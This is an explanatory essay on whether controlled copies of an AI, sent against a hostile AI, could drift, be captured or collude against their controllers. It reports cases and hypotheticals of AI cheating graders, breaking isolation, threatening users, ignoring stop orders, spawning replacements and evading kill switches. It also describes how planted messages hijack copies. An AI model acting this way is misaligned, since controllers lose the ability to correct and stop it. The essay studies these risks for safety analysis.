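# Can controlled copies of an AI system turn against their controllers? Value drift, correction and replicated agents

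## What is a copy of an AI, and what would count as turning on its controller?

Replicated AI agents are copies of one AI model that run at the same time, usually for the same person or organisation. Companies already run thousands of them. Under some proposals, if an AI became hostile and escaped human control, defenders would use many copies of an AI they still controlled to fight it. This would work only if the copies also stayed under control.

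Researchers treat the danger of copies turning on their controller as a case of loss of control. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) uses the term for the point when developers can no longer reliably predict or steer what a system does. Loss of control can be passive, when people hand over important decisions out of trust or competitive pressure, or active, when the AI itself evades or opposes human oversight. Copies that turn on their controller are an active case. The controller is whoever has the right to instruct, correct and stop the copies, and a constraint is a limit the controller sets on how a copy may do its task.

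### Weights, instances and context

A current AI model gets its behaviour from training on data, whereas older software followed rules that a programmer wrote. Training sets billions of numbers, called weights, which determine how the model responds to any input. The weights are stored in a file, and anyone with that file and a large enough computer can run the model. Each running copy is called an instance and has its own input, memory and task.

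An instance works from its context, which is text made up of its instructions, its own earlier steps, messages, and the results of any tools it has used. It reads the context and produces its next step, which is then added to the context. The weights normally stay fixed, so after three days on a job, an instance has a much longer context but the same weights it started with.

Many instances run as agents, which *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes as AIs that plan, carry out multi-step tasks and act on their surroundings with little or no human oversight. A model needs to be trained only once to run as a thousand agents. The operator loads the same file on many machines, and each machine can serve many contexts at once. A single conversation can even move between chips in different parts of the world, as Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026)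 point out in *How to Count AIs*. Two instances are separate because neither has the other's context, unless a shared file or a message connects them.

According to Arbel and colleagues, someone copying an agent can copy the weights alone, the weights and the system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of the context), or the whole conversation so far. The choice matters because an agent's goals come from several places. Training data and the examples and rewards used in later training shape the weights, so their influence is present in every copy of the weights. The system prompt, the user's request and the agent's surroundings affect it only through its context. Two instances of the same model can therefore have different goals from the start.

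People disagree about which of these things is "the AI". In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher David Chalmers argues that users talk to a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation, rather than to the abstract model or the hardware. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (Hao and Ho, 2026) lists five things that a model's "I" could refer to: its weights, the running instance, the model family, its goal or its preferences. Deleting a weights file destroys the "self" under one of these definitions but leaves it unharmed under another.

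Training can also greatly change what a model identifies as itself. Hao and Ho told five models about a second deployment with the same weights, context, goal and preferences, and fewer than 1% of the answers identified that deployment as the model itself. After training on plain statements that the model is its weights, the figure was 70%. For a controller, the practical difference is that orders and shutdowns go to instances, while repairing a defect that all the instances share requires changing the weights.

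### Four things people call clones

A second instance of the same weights is the closest to a true clone. It starts with every disposition that training produced, including the bad ones, but its history diverges from the original's as its context fills up.

Fine-tuning, the routine practice of training a copy further, changes the copy's weights. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives legal drafting and minority languages as uses for fine-tuning, and warns that it can also undo a model's earlier safety training. A fine-tuned copy may keep the original's name and manner but lack its constraints.

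A sub-agent is an agent that another agent creates or directs to do part of its work. It may run on the same weights as its director or on different ones. Arbel and colleagues open with an invented case that includes both kinds. A household assistant with permission to speed up the internet connection starts seventeen copies of itself, while small agents built on another company's model probe the router. Three months later the FBI arrives because the swarm routed traffic through a defence contractor's network, and nobody can establish which agent approved it. The scale is realistic, since the makers of Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, advertised that it could direct up to 100 sub-agents.

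A successor is an agent that takes over from the one that built it, possibly with new weights. An agent that influences its successor's design can pass on goals that the controller never intended. Hao and Ho gave models control over a successor. The models they had trained to identify with something that can be copied, such as weights or a goal, tended to build the successor as a continuation of themselves.

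These categories become less distinct over time. Arbel and colleagues compare a long-running agent to the ship of Theseus, whose crew replaced every plank at sea. The agent gets new weights, then a revised system prompt and a fresh context, until little of the original is left.

### Three outcomes behind one log entry

Suppose a company finds a hostile program spreading through its network. The company starts 500 copies of a model it controls, gives each copy a list of forty machines, and orders it to remove the program from those machines and touch no others. The next morning, the log for one copy shows that it logged in to machine 57, which was not on its list, and deleted the hostile program there.

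One explanation is that the copy was still pursuing the task the company had set, and broke a constraint that prevented a clean result. Machine 57 kept reinfecting two machines on the list, so the copy traced the source and cleaned it. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a real case on a larger scale, in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents broke their isolation from one another, largely to look for ways to cheat the program that scored their task.

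Another explanation is that the copy's values have changed. At some point in the job it began to seek access to machines as an end in itself, and the infection on machine 57 gave it a reason to go in. Deleting the hostile program helped the company, but the copy will keep its new access afterward.

The copy may instead serve someone other than its controller. The hostile system had planted a fake order from the company's security team that sent the copy to machine 57. The hostile system recorded the copy's password there, giving up one infected machine to get it.

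An observer with only the log cannot tell these cases apart, and the copy might report each time that it removed the hostile program. Arbel and colleagues note more generally that two instances can behave alike while pursuing different goals, or behave differently while pursuing the same one. Inspecting the weights does not settle the question either, because researchers cannot yet infer an agent's goals from them with any confidence.

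Changing the conditions can distinguish the three cases. If the company offers an approved way to get machine 57 cleaned, a copy that trespassed only to finish its task has no further reason to do so. A copy with changed values would keep collecting access even on an unrelated job. Removing the planted message should return the deceived copy to normal, provided that the hostile system affected nothing beyond the copy's context. But somebody has to suspect a problem first and then run these tests.

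If the company itself adds machine 57 to the list, the copy has not turned on its controller, because the controller authorised the change in its behaviour. *Claude's Constitution*, in which the AI company Anthropic describes how it wants its Claude models to behave, asks them not to undermine legitimate human oversight and adds that this does not mean blind obedience. By that standard, a copy that openly refuses to delete a file, but still stops when its controller tells it to, has not turned on its controller either.

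### Four routes

A shared fault is a defect in the original that every copy inherits. Arbel and colleagues use an analogy to explain how training can produce one. A puppy whose owner scolds it for urinating indoors may learn only to avoid the living room, and nobody finds out until somebody opens the bedroom door. The company's model might likewise have learned to respect lists except when a machine off the list causes the trouble. All 500 copies would then fail in the same circumstances, and using one copy to check another would not help much. Anthropic gives this risk as a reason for human oversight, since any version of Claude could turn out to have harmful values, which people need to find and correct before they spread.

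A copy of a sound original can also change after it is made. Further training can change its weights, and its behaviour can shift as work accumulates in its context. Researchers have mostly studied the second kind of change, which they call goal drift and measure as a departure of an agent's behaviour from its assigned goal during a task. In *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike and colleagues (2025) tested for it with agents that traded shares in a simulation. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) used the same simulation and scored drift from 0 (all the money in shares that served the assigned goal) to 1 (all of it in shares that worked against that goal).

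Value drift is a stronger notion, meaning a lasting change in what a copy pursues or respects, compared with the original. A high goal-drift score does not establish it. In one test by Menon and colleagues, GPT-5-mini strayed from its goal under one version of the instructions, but kept to it when the researchers stated explicitly that it had to use the whole budget, including shares already in the portfolio. The model was the same in both runs, so the drift was at least partly due to the wording. Clearing the context may also remove a change that exists only there, but it does not remove a change in the weights.

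In capture, the hostile system takes over a copy. The easier method is to write text that the copy will read and mistake for an order, as with the message about machine 57. If the hostile system can reach the computers running the copies, it could also alter their weights or replace them. Checking a copy after such tampering is hard in principle as well as in practice. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, proved that no general procedure can decide, for every agent an adversary might have modified, whether it will ever stop meeting the conditions for accepting correction.

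A copy might also side with other AIs, either its fellow copies or the hostile system, even if no one has tampered with it. Identical weights do not determine whether it would. Arbel and colleagues note that an agent's goals may be indexical, meaning that it counts a goal as met only if it achieves the goal itself, much as a climber does not count a friend's ascent of Kilimanjaro. Copies with indexical goals could be indifferent to one another, but copies that all want the same state of the world have more reason to cover for each other, because their goal can still be met if one of them stops and the rest carry on.

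The same route can lead to different outcomes. A shared fault could be a weak regard for constraints, a bad value, or a readiness to believe planted orders. The last would make the copies much easier to capture, because a message that fools one copy would probably fool most of the others.

### Correction when nobody is watching

*Corrigibility* (Soares et al., 2015) introduced the idea of a corrigible agent, one that cooperates with what its makers regard as a correction, including shutdown. By default, a goal-directed agent has a reason to resist correction. Recursive corrigibility extends the requirement to every agent that the first one creates, and to the agents they create in turn. The formal conditions for corrigibility also include this extension.

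*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2019) defines a corrigible agent as one that does not resist when authorised parties try to change its goals and constraints. The limit to authorised parties matters because a hostile system could easily subvert a copy that accepted changes from anyone.

With a single agent under a watchful supervisor, drift may lead to only one mistake and a restart. With many copies, it is much more likely that at least one will drift. If each of the 500 copies independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of drifting seriously on any given day, the chance that at least one has drifted is about 39% after one day (1 − 0.999^500) and more than 99% after ten. If the copies share a fault, they no longer drift independently, and there may be long quiet stretches before a day on which all 500 go wrong together.

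The company also cannot rely on closer monitoring. Arbel and colleagues argue that people cannot practicably monitor every decision an agent makes, because the surveillance would cost far more than the agent is worth. Reviewing decisions afterwards is difficult too. METR's three investigators had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts from the OpenAI incident, and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that they described as often unreliable. A controller in that position will learn of most drift late, after the copy has acted and perhaps after it has started sub-agents of its own. The remedy then depends on whether the copy and its sub-agents still accept correction.

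## Why send copies of an AI against a hostile one?

A controller who sends copies of an AI after a hostile one risks the copies drifting but gains speed and numbers that people cannot match. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, in *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, points out that an AI on one computer can copy itself to every other computer it can access, and that the copies can pool what they learn. Suppose a hostile system holds 1,000 machines and doubles that number every hour. A team that takes six hours to agree on a response will face 64,000. If the team then cleans 99.9% of them, 64 will stay infected, and at the same growth rate the hostile system will hold more than 64,000 again ten hours later.

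Copies of a controlled AI might keep up with a hostile one. The controller could start thousands of them within minutes, and each could examine an unfamiliar machine and work out how to remove what it found there.

In exercises, people who face this problem tend to want a weapon but don't know what kind. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a crisis game called Robot Insurgency at RAND, an American research organisation. In total, 50 players acted as the US president's senior security advisers. They were first told that a cyberattack had killed 26 people in Los Angeles through vehicles, drones, and water and power systems. A week later in game time, they learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried out the attack and were spreading around the world.

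In all four runs, the players wanted to counterattack the agents but were unsure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. Some players in every run also argued that defending against AI-enabled attacks would probably require AI. About two-thirds of the players were analysts rather than current or former officials, and the game did not test whether any response would work. The game is evidence that a government in a crisis would look for such a weapon and not have one ready.

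### What the alternatives would cost

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), Michael Vermeer, a RAND scientist who also worked on the exercise, compares AI weapons with two blunter responses. He considers only the extreme case, in which the hostile system threatens a catastrophe and has spread around the world or soon will, and the United States has to act alone and at short notice.

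One response to a hostile AI is to explode nuclear weapons at high altitude, which produces electromagnetic pulses that can destroy electronics on the ground. Each pulse would be strong over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 explosions. Ordinary building materials would shield much indoor equipment, perhaps including the large computing centres that matter most, while the power grid could be badly damaged. Other nuclear states might also mistake the explosions for a first strike and retaliate.

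The other response is to shut down the internet. The easiest target is probably the domain name system, which translates website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations run its 13 root servers, and nine of them are based in the United States. But many other servers keep copies of the records, so most lookups would keep working for about a day, and a hostile AI could use the numerical addresses directly. Blocking the routing of traffic would require control over nearly all of the largest network providers, most of which are probably outside the United States. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the hostile system. People would still have to remove it from the infected machines and organise that work without the internet.

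Vermeer therefore rates AI tools as more likely to work, though he also calls them highly speculative. He leaves out local measures such as cutting the power to a data centre. Those would probably be the better choice if defenders knew where the hostile system was.

### Digital vermin and hunter/killer AI

The first of the two AI tools would starve the hostile system of computing power. Edward Geist, another RAND researcher, imagined digital organisms that escape from a simulation and go feral on real computers. Vermeer considers releasing something similar on purpose. These "digital vermin" would spread to the machines that the hostile system was using and fill their processors with useless calculations. They would need to be able to hack into a machine, stay there, and modify themselves as the hostile system adapted. Ideally they would also have a kill switch, so that people could get rid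 of them after the crisis.

"Hunter/killer AI" would track down the hostile system and delete it. It would need the same hacking skills, and would have to be able to disrupt, contain or eradicate an opponent that adapts and has a lot of computing power. It would also have to stay under human control or be effectively aligned with people, meaning its goals were compatible with theirs. Vermeer doesn't set this condition for the vermin, and treats even their kill switch as optional.

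He assumes the copies would have the necessary hacking skills, because by then the hostile system would have shown that an AI can have them. This assumes that the hostile system has not closed the security holes it used. If it has, the copies will need to find new ones.

Vermeer describes both weapons as narrow tools whose agency their makers have removed or restricted. Such a tool seems unlikely to meet his requirements, because a program needs a good deal of agency to outwit an intelligent opponent on machines its makers have never seen. A government in a hurry would probably give hacking tools and orders to copies of a capable general model it already had.

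### Independence against control

Vermeer doubts that a hunter can be both strong enough to win and under control. The hostile system acts without anyone's permission, so a hunter that needs permission may lose to it. Giving the hunter the same independence may make it just as hard to control as its target.

The company with 500 copies faced a small version of this dilemma. Its lists kept each copy away from systems it had no reason to touch, but they also let the hostile program shelter on machine 57. Without the lists, the copies could have cleaned machine 57 at once, but the company would have lost an easy way to notice a copy going where it should not.

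Controllers could pair the hunter with a second AI that acts as a guardrail. Vermeer mentions this option but fears that guardrails would hold the hunter back too much for it to compete.

He is more hopeful about computing power. The hostile system would have to steal computing power from scattered devices and fight their defences, whereas a government could give the hunters whole data centres. That would allow more copies and more reasoning by each one, which might make up for the constraints. The argument depends on his assumption that an AI's capability is in practice tied to the computing power it has.

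Extra computing power would help with some constraints more than others. More copies can search for a different method when the controller forbids one, such as disabling a hospital's computers, but they only make the queue longer when a person has to approve every risky step. If each copy asks for one approval an hour and a reviewer needs two minutes to decide, the company would need 17 reviewers working without a break for its 500 copies, and about 1,700 for 50,000. It would soon be tempted to let the copies approve their own steps.

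The advantage would also shrink if the hostile AI captured data centres. This could plausibly happen in Vermeer's scenario, where it may be highly integrated with key systems and able to run without human maintenance.

### The trouble with a kill switch

AI companies are already building kill switches, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), but researchers do not yet know whether people can stop a system designed to evade them. A copy sent to hunt a hostile AI would come close to being such a system, because it must be able to stay on a machine while the hostile AI tries to remove it. The same skill would help it resist its controller.

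Vermeer gives two reasons why a controller might build digital vermin without a kill switch. Stopping the hostile system could be so urgent that the clean-up can wait. The hostile system might also discover the switch and use it, which would remove the vermin when people needed them most.

Cryptography could solve part of this problem. The controller could sign the stop order with a secret key and give the copies only a public key, which can check a signature but not produce one. The hostile system could then take a captured copy apart without learning how to forge the order. But it could still block the order from reaching the copies, which would keep working after the controller wanted them to stop.

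Alternatively, the copies could shut down unless they received a signed renewal every hour. This is safer for bystanders if a copy loses contact, but the hostile system can then disable the copies by jamming their communications. Neither design works on a machine that the hostile system fully controls, because there it can rewrite the part of the copy that checks signatures.

Communications would be unreliable in any case. In one run of the RAND exercise, players warned that the hostile agents would probably have compromised much of the world's telecommunications. Vermeer also suggests combining his options, for example by releasing AI tools first and then shutting down parts of the internet, which could cut the controller off from its own copies.

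### Good AI against bad AI

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told TIME in January 2024 that if an AI behaved badly, "smarter, good AIs" would take it down, much as police or armies deal with people. He gave a fuller argument that March on the Lex Fridman Podcast. He expects AI to advance gradually rather than jump to superintelligence, with many groups building more capable systems and learning to constrain them as they go. He thinks some will succeed, so an AI that goes wrong will face well-behaved AIs that can be used against it.

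LeCun also argues that an AI will not want to dominate anyone unless people build that desire into it. He says humans and baboons have the desire because they are social species, while orangutans are almost as smart as people and lack it. If he is right, a hunter would have no motive of its own to turn on its controller. His general view does not seem to have changed. According to Belshaw's summary in *On the importance of Open Source AI* (2026), LeCun said in a keynote that year that fears around AI are overblown.

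In *AI Safety Paradox*, the AI researcher Richard Socher assumes that any system has a large but finite number of weak points, N, and that finding and closing each one costs c. A defender with a budget of N × c, he argues, can close them all, and the attacker then gains nothing by spending more. As intelligence gets cheaper, c falls, and closing every weak point becomes affordable.

This is a good reason to use AI to secure machines before an attack, but a weaker reason to send hunters afterwards. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* explains that defenders usually have to protect many weak points, while an attacker needs only one. Hunters face a similar problem after a successful attack because they have to find every copy of the hostile system, which can start again from a single surviving copy.

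Bengio accepts part of LeCun's case. In *AI and Catastrophic Risk* (2023), he writes that against an enemy smarter than people, "it seems logical to employ assistance that also surpasses human intelligence". But he warns that these assistants could themselves go rogue, and that nobody knows how to build an AI that is guaranteed to be safe. He proposes that independent non-profit laboratories in several democracies develop defensive AI together. They would share their progress with one another but keep their methods secret from outsiders, so that a hostile AI could not prepare for them. If one laboratory then lost control of an AI, the others would have several at least as capable to send against it. However, sharing progress could also give all their AIs the same fault.

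In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, Bengio disputes the view that good AIs will win because most owners have good intentions. He argues that an owner's good intentions do not guarantee that the AI will behave well. He also doubts that a majority of good AIs would necessarily defeat a hostile minority, because the attacker can choose a weapon that favours attack. A hostile AI could develop a biological weapon in secret and release it all at once, while the good AIs were still looking for a cure. Human attackers have to worry that the disease will reach their own side, but an AI that wanted to eliminate humanity would not. Even if copies sent against the hostile AI later cleared every infected computer, they would be too late to prevent the release.

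Much of the disagreement is about how suddenly AI will improve. Bengio, in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, agrees that a large and diverse set of safe AIs should help if they are about as intelligent as the hostile one. He worries most about a breakthrough that puts a single system far ahead of the rest, which would leave LeCun's AI police outmatched.

The FAQ also gives a formula for the overall risk:

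risk = A × [1 − (1 − B) × (1 − C)] × (1 − D)

A is the probability that within ten years people will know how to build a superhuman AI at a price a midsize company can afford. B is the probability that someone then orders such an AI to do something catastrophic, and C is the probability that someone's instructions make one autonomous and dangerously misaligned. D is the probability that society's defences prevent a catastrophe. With invented values of 0.5 for A, 0.2 for B, 0.2 for C and 0.5 for D, the risk of catastrophe is 9%.

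Good hunters would raise D. If they raised it to 0.7, the risk would fall to 5.4%. But hunters are powerful autonomous AIs too, so building them could also raise C. If C rose to 0.5, the risk would return to 9%, its level without the hunters. Bengio gives an example of how this might happen in cyberwar. A military AI ordered to destroy an enemy's computer systems might conclude that it first needs more data and experience, and come to treat the enemy's people as obstacles.

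Another reason for caution is that LeCun himself told the Lex Fridman Podcast that large language models are not controllable. He favoured a different design, in which a system chooses its output by optimising an objective that includes guardrails. Most agents that a controller could send today run on language models, so his argument supports sending a kind of agent that is not ready yet.

The comparison with police also has limits. TIME's interviewer objected that police and armies have a monopoly on force, which no one would have if powerful AI were freely available. LeCun answered that many Americans own powerful weapons even though the police have the legal monopoly. His answer does not address who controls the police. A city can dismiss or prosecute an officer who abuses the job, and a controller would need comparable power over its hunters.

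The hostile system's existence would be a reason to doubt the copies sent against it. It would mean that training or security had already failed at least once, and the copies would probably have been made with the same methods, or even from the same model.

### Reaper and Welchia

People have sent self-spreading programs to delete other programs. In 1971 Bob Thomas, a programmer at the American company BBN, wrote Creeper, which moved between computers on the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, and displayed a message daring people to catch it. His colleague Ray Tomlinson wrote a version that copied itself as it moved, and then wrote Reaper, which travelled through the network and deleted Creeper. This was an experiment on a small research network, and it caused no known harm.

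A worm is a program that spreads from one computer to another by itself. In August 2003, a worm called Blaster was infecting Windows computers through a flaw that Microsoft had fixed in July, but many owners had not installed the fix. About a week later, an unknown author released a second worm, Welchia, which got in through the same flaw, deleted Blaster, tried to download and install Microsoft's fix, restarted the computer and looked for others to infect. Welchia was programmed to delete itself once the year was 2004.

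Each copy looked for computers by sending out a stream of short messages and checking which addresses replied. One copy caused little trouble, but thousands could overwhelm an organisation's network. Welchia disrupted check-in at Air Canada and clogged the internal network of the US Navy and Marine Corps. In September it led the State Department to shut down its visa-screening system for several hours. It also restarted people's computers without permission and installed software that the owners had not tested.

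Every copy of Welchia followed its instructions, but its author apparently had not worked out what thousands of copies would do together on networks of all kinds. Robert Tappan Morris had made a similar mistake in 1988. His worm checked whether a computer already had a copy, but one time in seven it installed another anyway, in case the owner had set the computer to falsely report that it had one. At that rate, enough copies accumulated to bring many machines to a standstill.

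Welchia's author also had no way to send new instructions, so could not bring the expiry date forward when the harm became clear. One advantage of the date as a kill switch was that it did not depend on a message that somebody could block or forge, but anyone who controlled a computer's clock could trigger it early.

An AI agent might have avoided Welchia's mistake. It could notice that a network was slowing down, send fewer messages, and ask its controller what to do. However, this flexibility also makes the agent harder to predict. Every copy of Welchia ran the same short program, so an engineer who took one apart could learn how the others would act and write a tool to remove them. Blaster also ran a fixed program and could not persuade Welchia to leave it alone, whereas a hostile AI could plant messages for the copies hunting it. An engineer who examined one copy might then learn little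 about how another would act if it had read different messages.

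## How can identical copies come to behave differently?

Computers can copy a file exactly, so the ten-thousandth copy of a model's weights can match the first in every digit. This is a strong reason to doubt that copies of an AI would drift apart. Human organisations, by contrast, lose sight of their founders' aims because people forget, retire and die.

### Checksums and stored originals

A controller can check that a copy matches the original with a checksum, a short number that a program computes from the whole file. SHA-256, a common method, produces a checksum 256 binary digits long for a file of any size. Changing a single digit of the weights changes about half the digits of the checksum, and an accidentally damaged file has about a 1 in 10^77 chance of producing the same checksum as the original. The controller computes the original's checksum once, stores it safely, and compares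 it with the checksum of every copy.

A controller can also use stored originals to repair errors. Suppose the controller keeps a file of ten trillion digits in three places, and each digit has a one in a billion chance of flipping between inspections. Each copy picks up about 10,000 errors. If the controller takes a majority vote among the three copies on each digit, the repaired file will contain an error only about once in 30,000 inspections.

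In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do, would make it technically possible to preserve a detailed statement of a wide variety of values without losing information. In their view, institutions run by such AIs could then competently pursue those values for millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

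The AIs in such an institution would still have to learn, and learning would change their weights. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* describes a remedy in which people store the original AGI in several places and reload it from time to time to check whether later AIs still keep to the original goals. The essay compares this to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to rule on the US Constitution.

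This argument assumes a rich and patient institution that faces no serious opposition. A controller fighting a hostile system has less time and cannot protect every machine. Today's models also store skills and values in the same weights, so a controller cannot freeze the values while the rest of the model learns. A controller who forbids any change to the weights also gives up whatever the copies could have learned that way. A matching checksum confirms which weights a copy has, but not what is in its context.

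### Differences that leave the weights alone

Two copies have different contexts as soon as they start different jobs, and this can change their behaviour dramatically. Understanding AI's *The many masks LLMs wear* recounts how, in February 2024, a Reddit user found a question that made Microsoft's Copilot chatbot insist that its name was SupremacyAGI and that it was the user's master. Other people pasted in the same question, and Copilot threatened one of them with torture and death. The question had changed Copilot's behaviour without changing its weights, and starting a new conversation would have undone the effect. But every copy was vulnerable to the same question until Microsoft patched the problem a few days later.

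Copies with the same weights and the same context can also act differently. A language model computes a probability for each possible next piece of text, and the program that runs it usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. Suppose the company's 500 copies all reach a point where the model gives a 99% chance to asking permission and a 1% chance to logging in to a machine that isn't on the list. About five of them will log in. Their context will then include having broken the rule, which may make them more likely to break it again.

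This randomness doesn't change a copy's values, and a reset doesn't remove it, so a restarted copy has the same 1% chance as before. The company could set the program to always choose the most probable step, but then all 500 copies would tend to make the same mistakes.

Changes in memory are harder to classify. Many agents keep notes that they read at the start of each new job. If a copy writes in its notes that the lists of machines are out of date and not worth following, it will ignore its list on every later job. The change lasts, so it counts as value drift, although the copy's weights would still pass the checksum. Restarting the copy with its notes intact doesn't undo the change. Deleting the notes restores the original, but also erases everything useful the copy had learned about the network. Experiments on goal drift mostly study an earlier stage, when the change builds up during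 a single task.

### Differences that change the weights

Training a copy further on one subject can alter its values well beyond that subject. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes a 2025 experiment in which Owain Evans and colleagues trained a well-behaved model to write insecure computer code. The model began to behave badly outside coding too. It suggested theft as a way to make money and named Hitler when asked for its favourite historical figure.

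Richard Qi and colleagues at Anthropic got a narrower result in August 2026. They trained a version of Claude, which they called "Hacker Opus", on the worst automatically graded tasks they could find, many of which rewarded cheating. It cheated readily on graded tasks but still refused to help an ordinary user with a terrorist plot. It complied when they told it that it would be graded and made the grader easy to see. This suggests that a retrained copy could pass an ethics test set by its controller and still be dangerous in conditions that resemble its training.

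Even the same training can produce different results. Zhong (2026), in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, trained a small model 60 times by reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring answers more likely. The model scored its own answers from 0 to 9. Every run started from the same weights, used the same questions in the same order, and asked for the score in one of two ways. The finished models included a Party loyalist, one that professed love for the universe and one that produced strings of hyphenated words. Some of this variety must have come from chance differences in the early answers, which the model's own scores then reinforced. Zhong calls it a toy project. A controller who set the scores would leave less room for chance.

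Reloading the stored weights undoes further training completely, if the controller has weights from before the damage and knows that it needs them.

A copy may also change itself. It could rewrite its standing instructions or notes, or retrain its weights if it had access to them and enough computing power. Vermeer's digital vermin would have to modify themselves to keep up with the hostile system. A checksum would then help little, because it would flag helpful and harmful changes alike. A reset would still work in principle, but a copy that can rewrite itself might also be able to disable the program that resets it.

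### One failure in ten thousand

How much harm these differences do depends partly on whether copies fail separately or together. Suppose a controller runs 10,000 copies, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of turning on the controller during a job. If the failures are independent, the chance that at least one copy fails is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ 63%.

If the copies instead share one fault, and the job has a 1 in 10,000 chance of triggering it, then almost always none of them fail, but when the job does trigger it, all 10,000 fail together. The expected number of failures is one in both cases.

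Which case is worse depends on how many failures the controller can survive. If the loyal copies can contain up to nine rogue ones, independent failures are very unlikely to cause a disaster, because the chance of ten or more is about 1 in 9 million. The shared fault is then about 900 times as likely to cause one. But if a single rogue copy is enough to cause a disaster, independent failures will cause one about 63% of the time, and the shared fault only 0.01% of the time.

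It isn't possible to tell which case applies from a low failure rate in testing. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports results from the startup Gray Swan, which measured how often AI agents cheat across 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated 4.1% of the time. A model that cheated at random in 4% of all attempts would score about the same as Fable, and so would one that always cheated in one scenario and never in the other 24, if every scenario counted equally. If ten thousand copies of the first model each had one opportunity to cheat, about 400 would do so, and the controller would soon notice. The same number of copies of the second model could behave perfectly for months and then all cheat when they encountered that one scenario.

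Exact copying makes a shared fault more persistent. The checksum protects a defect in the weights along with everything else, and resetting a copy to the original brings the defect back.

A model may have a disposition that no earlier situation has brought out, and such a fault could turn thousands of copies against their controllers at once, without any plot for a monitor to detect beforehand. Suppose that news of a coup reaches all the copies on the same morning, and two rival groups both claim to be the rightful controller. None of the copies has faced this before, and they may all resolve it in the same way. Long reflection could have a similar effect. Copies that run for months can reason about their goals for longer than any test allowed, and if one reaches a new conclusion and sends its argument to the others, they will probably find it convincing for the same reasons.

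The controller could divide the work among ten unrelated models, with 1,000 copies of each. If each model had an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of a failure shared by all its copies, the chance of losing all 10,000 copies would be close to zero, but the chance of losing at least 1,000 would rise to about 1 in 1,000.

### When a variant copies itself faster

A small difference can matter a great deal if a copy passes it on. Suppose that one copy in a million has slightly different notes, which lead it to start new copies 5% faster per generation than the rest, and that the new copies inherit the notes. The ratio of variants to ordinary copies grows by a factor of 1.05 in each generation, so they reach equal numbers after

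ln(1,000,000) / ln(1.05) ≈ 283 generations.

The variants would be easy to miss for most of that time, making up about 0.01% of all copies after 100 generations and 1.7% after 200. Their share then grows quickly, going from 1% to half of all copies in about 94 generations and reaching 99% in another 94. If the agents copied themselves every hour, the variants would make up half of all copies in 12 days. If a generation were a yearly model release, it would take almost three centuries.

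Many variants would die out early by bad luck. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane calculated in 1927 that a single mutant with a small advantage s has about a 2s chance of establishing itself, or 10% here. But new variants would keep appearing in a large population.

The controller can stop this process by starting every new copy from the stored original. Variants would still arise, but new copies would not inherit their advantage. Resetting all the copies every 100 generations would also keep this variant rare. The danger returns when a copy gives its own notes to the copies it starts, or when a company trains its next version on the work of its most successful agents.

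The company with 500 copies might do this without thinking of it as breeding. Suppose it ranks the copies each night by how many machines they have cleaned and gives the notes of the best 50 to all the others. Copies that stray from their lists can clean more machines, so after a few nights most of the notes may describe how to stray. The hostile system would also select among the copies by deleting those that were easiest to find. Even a recall would select among them. If 495 copies obeyed an order to stop while five ignored it and started replacements, only those five and their descendants would be running the next morning.

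Selection can also favour copies that behave differently from one another. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) applies an evolutionary model by Brennan and Lo to AI agents that people keep or discard according to how they behave. All the instances of an agent face the same situation at once, so having many instances does not spread the risk. Suppose people reward one action on 90% of days and its opposite on the rest. A line of copies that always took the more popular action would lose every member the first day people rewarded the opposite. In the simplest version of Brennan and Lo's model, the line that grows fastest in the long run is one whose copies each choose at random, with a 90% chance of taking the popular action. The copies inherit this tendency to choose at random, so using a checksum to keep them identical would preserve it.

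### Which traits does training favour?

Reinforcement learning is also a form of selection, because it makes some of a model's possible answers more common and others rarer. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show that it follows the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how the average level of a trait changes between generations. For a trait that anyone can read off from an answer, such as flattery, the equation reduces to

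change in the trait = Cov(ω, s).

Here s is how strongly an answer shows the trait, and ω is the answer's probability after a training step divided by its probability before. The covariance, Cov, is positive if answers with the trait tend to gain probability. Suppose that 10% of a model's answers flatter the user, and that one step multiplies the probability of those answers by 1.09 and of all others by 0.99. The share of flattering answers rises to 10.9%, even if flattery was not part of the scoring rule. If no answer shows a trait, training cannot select for it, so the trait cannot spread.

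To test this, Soubki and Tan's team gave a small model multiple-choice arithmetic questions, each with a hint about the answer, and rewarded it only for correct answers. When the hints in training were right at least half the time, the model followed almost every wrong hint in later tests. The equation closely predicted the change. However, following the hint often earned the reward, so the behavior was as much a shortcut that training encouraged as an accidental trait.

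Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, predicts more broadly that, for the same amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many kinds of task, such as seeking reward. The prediction comes from Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework that measures the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The paper checks the framework against several training set-ups and models.

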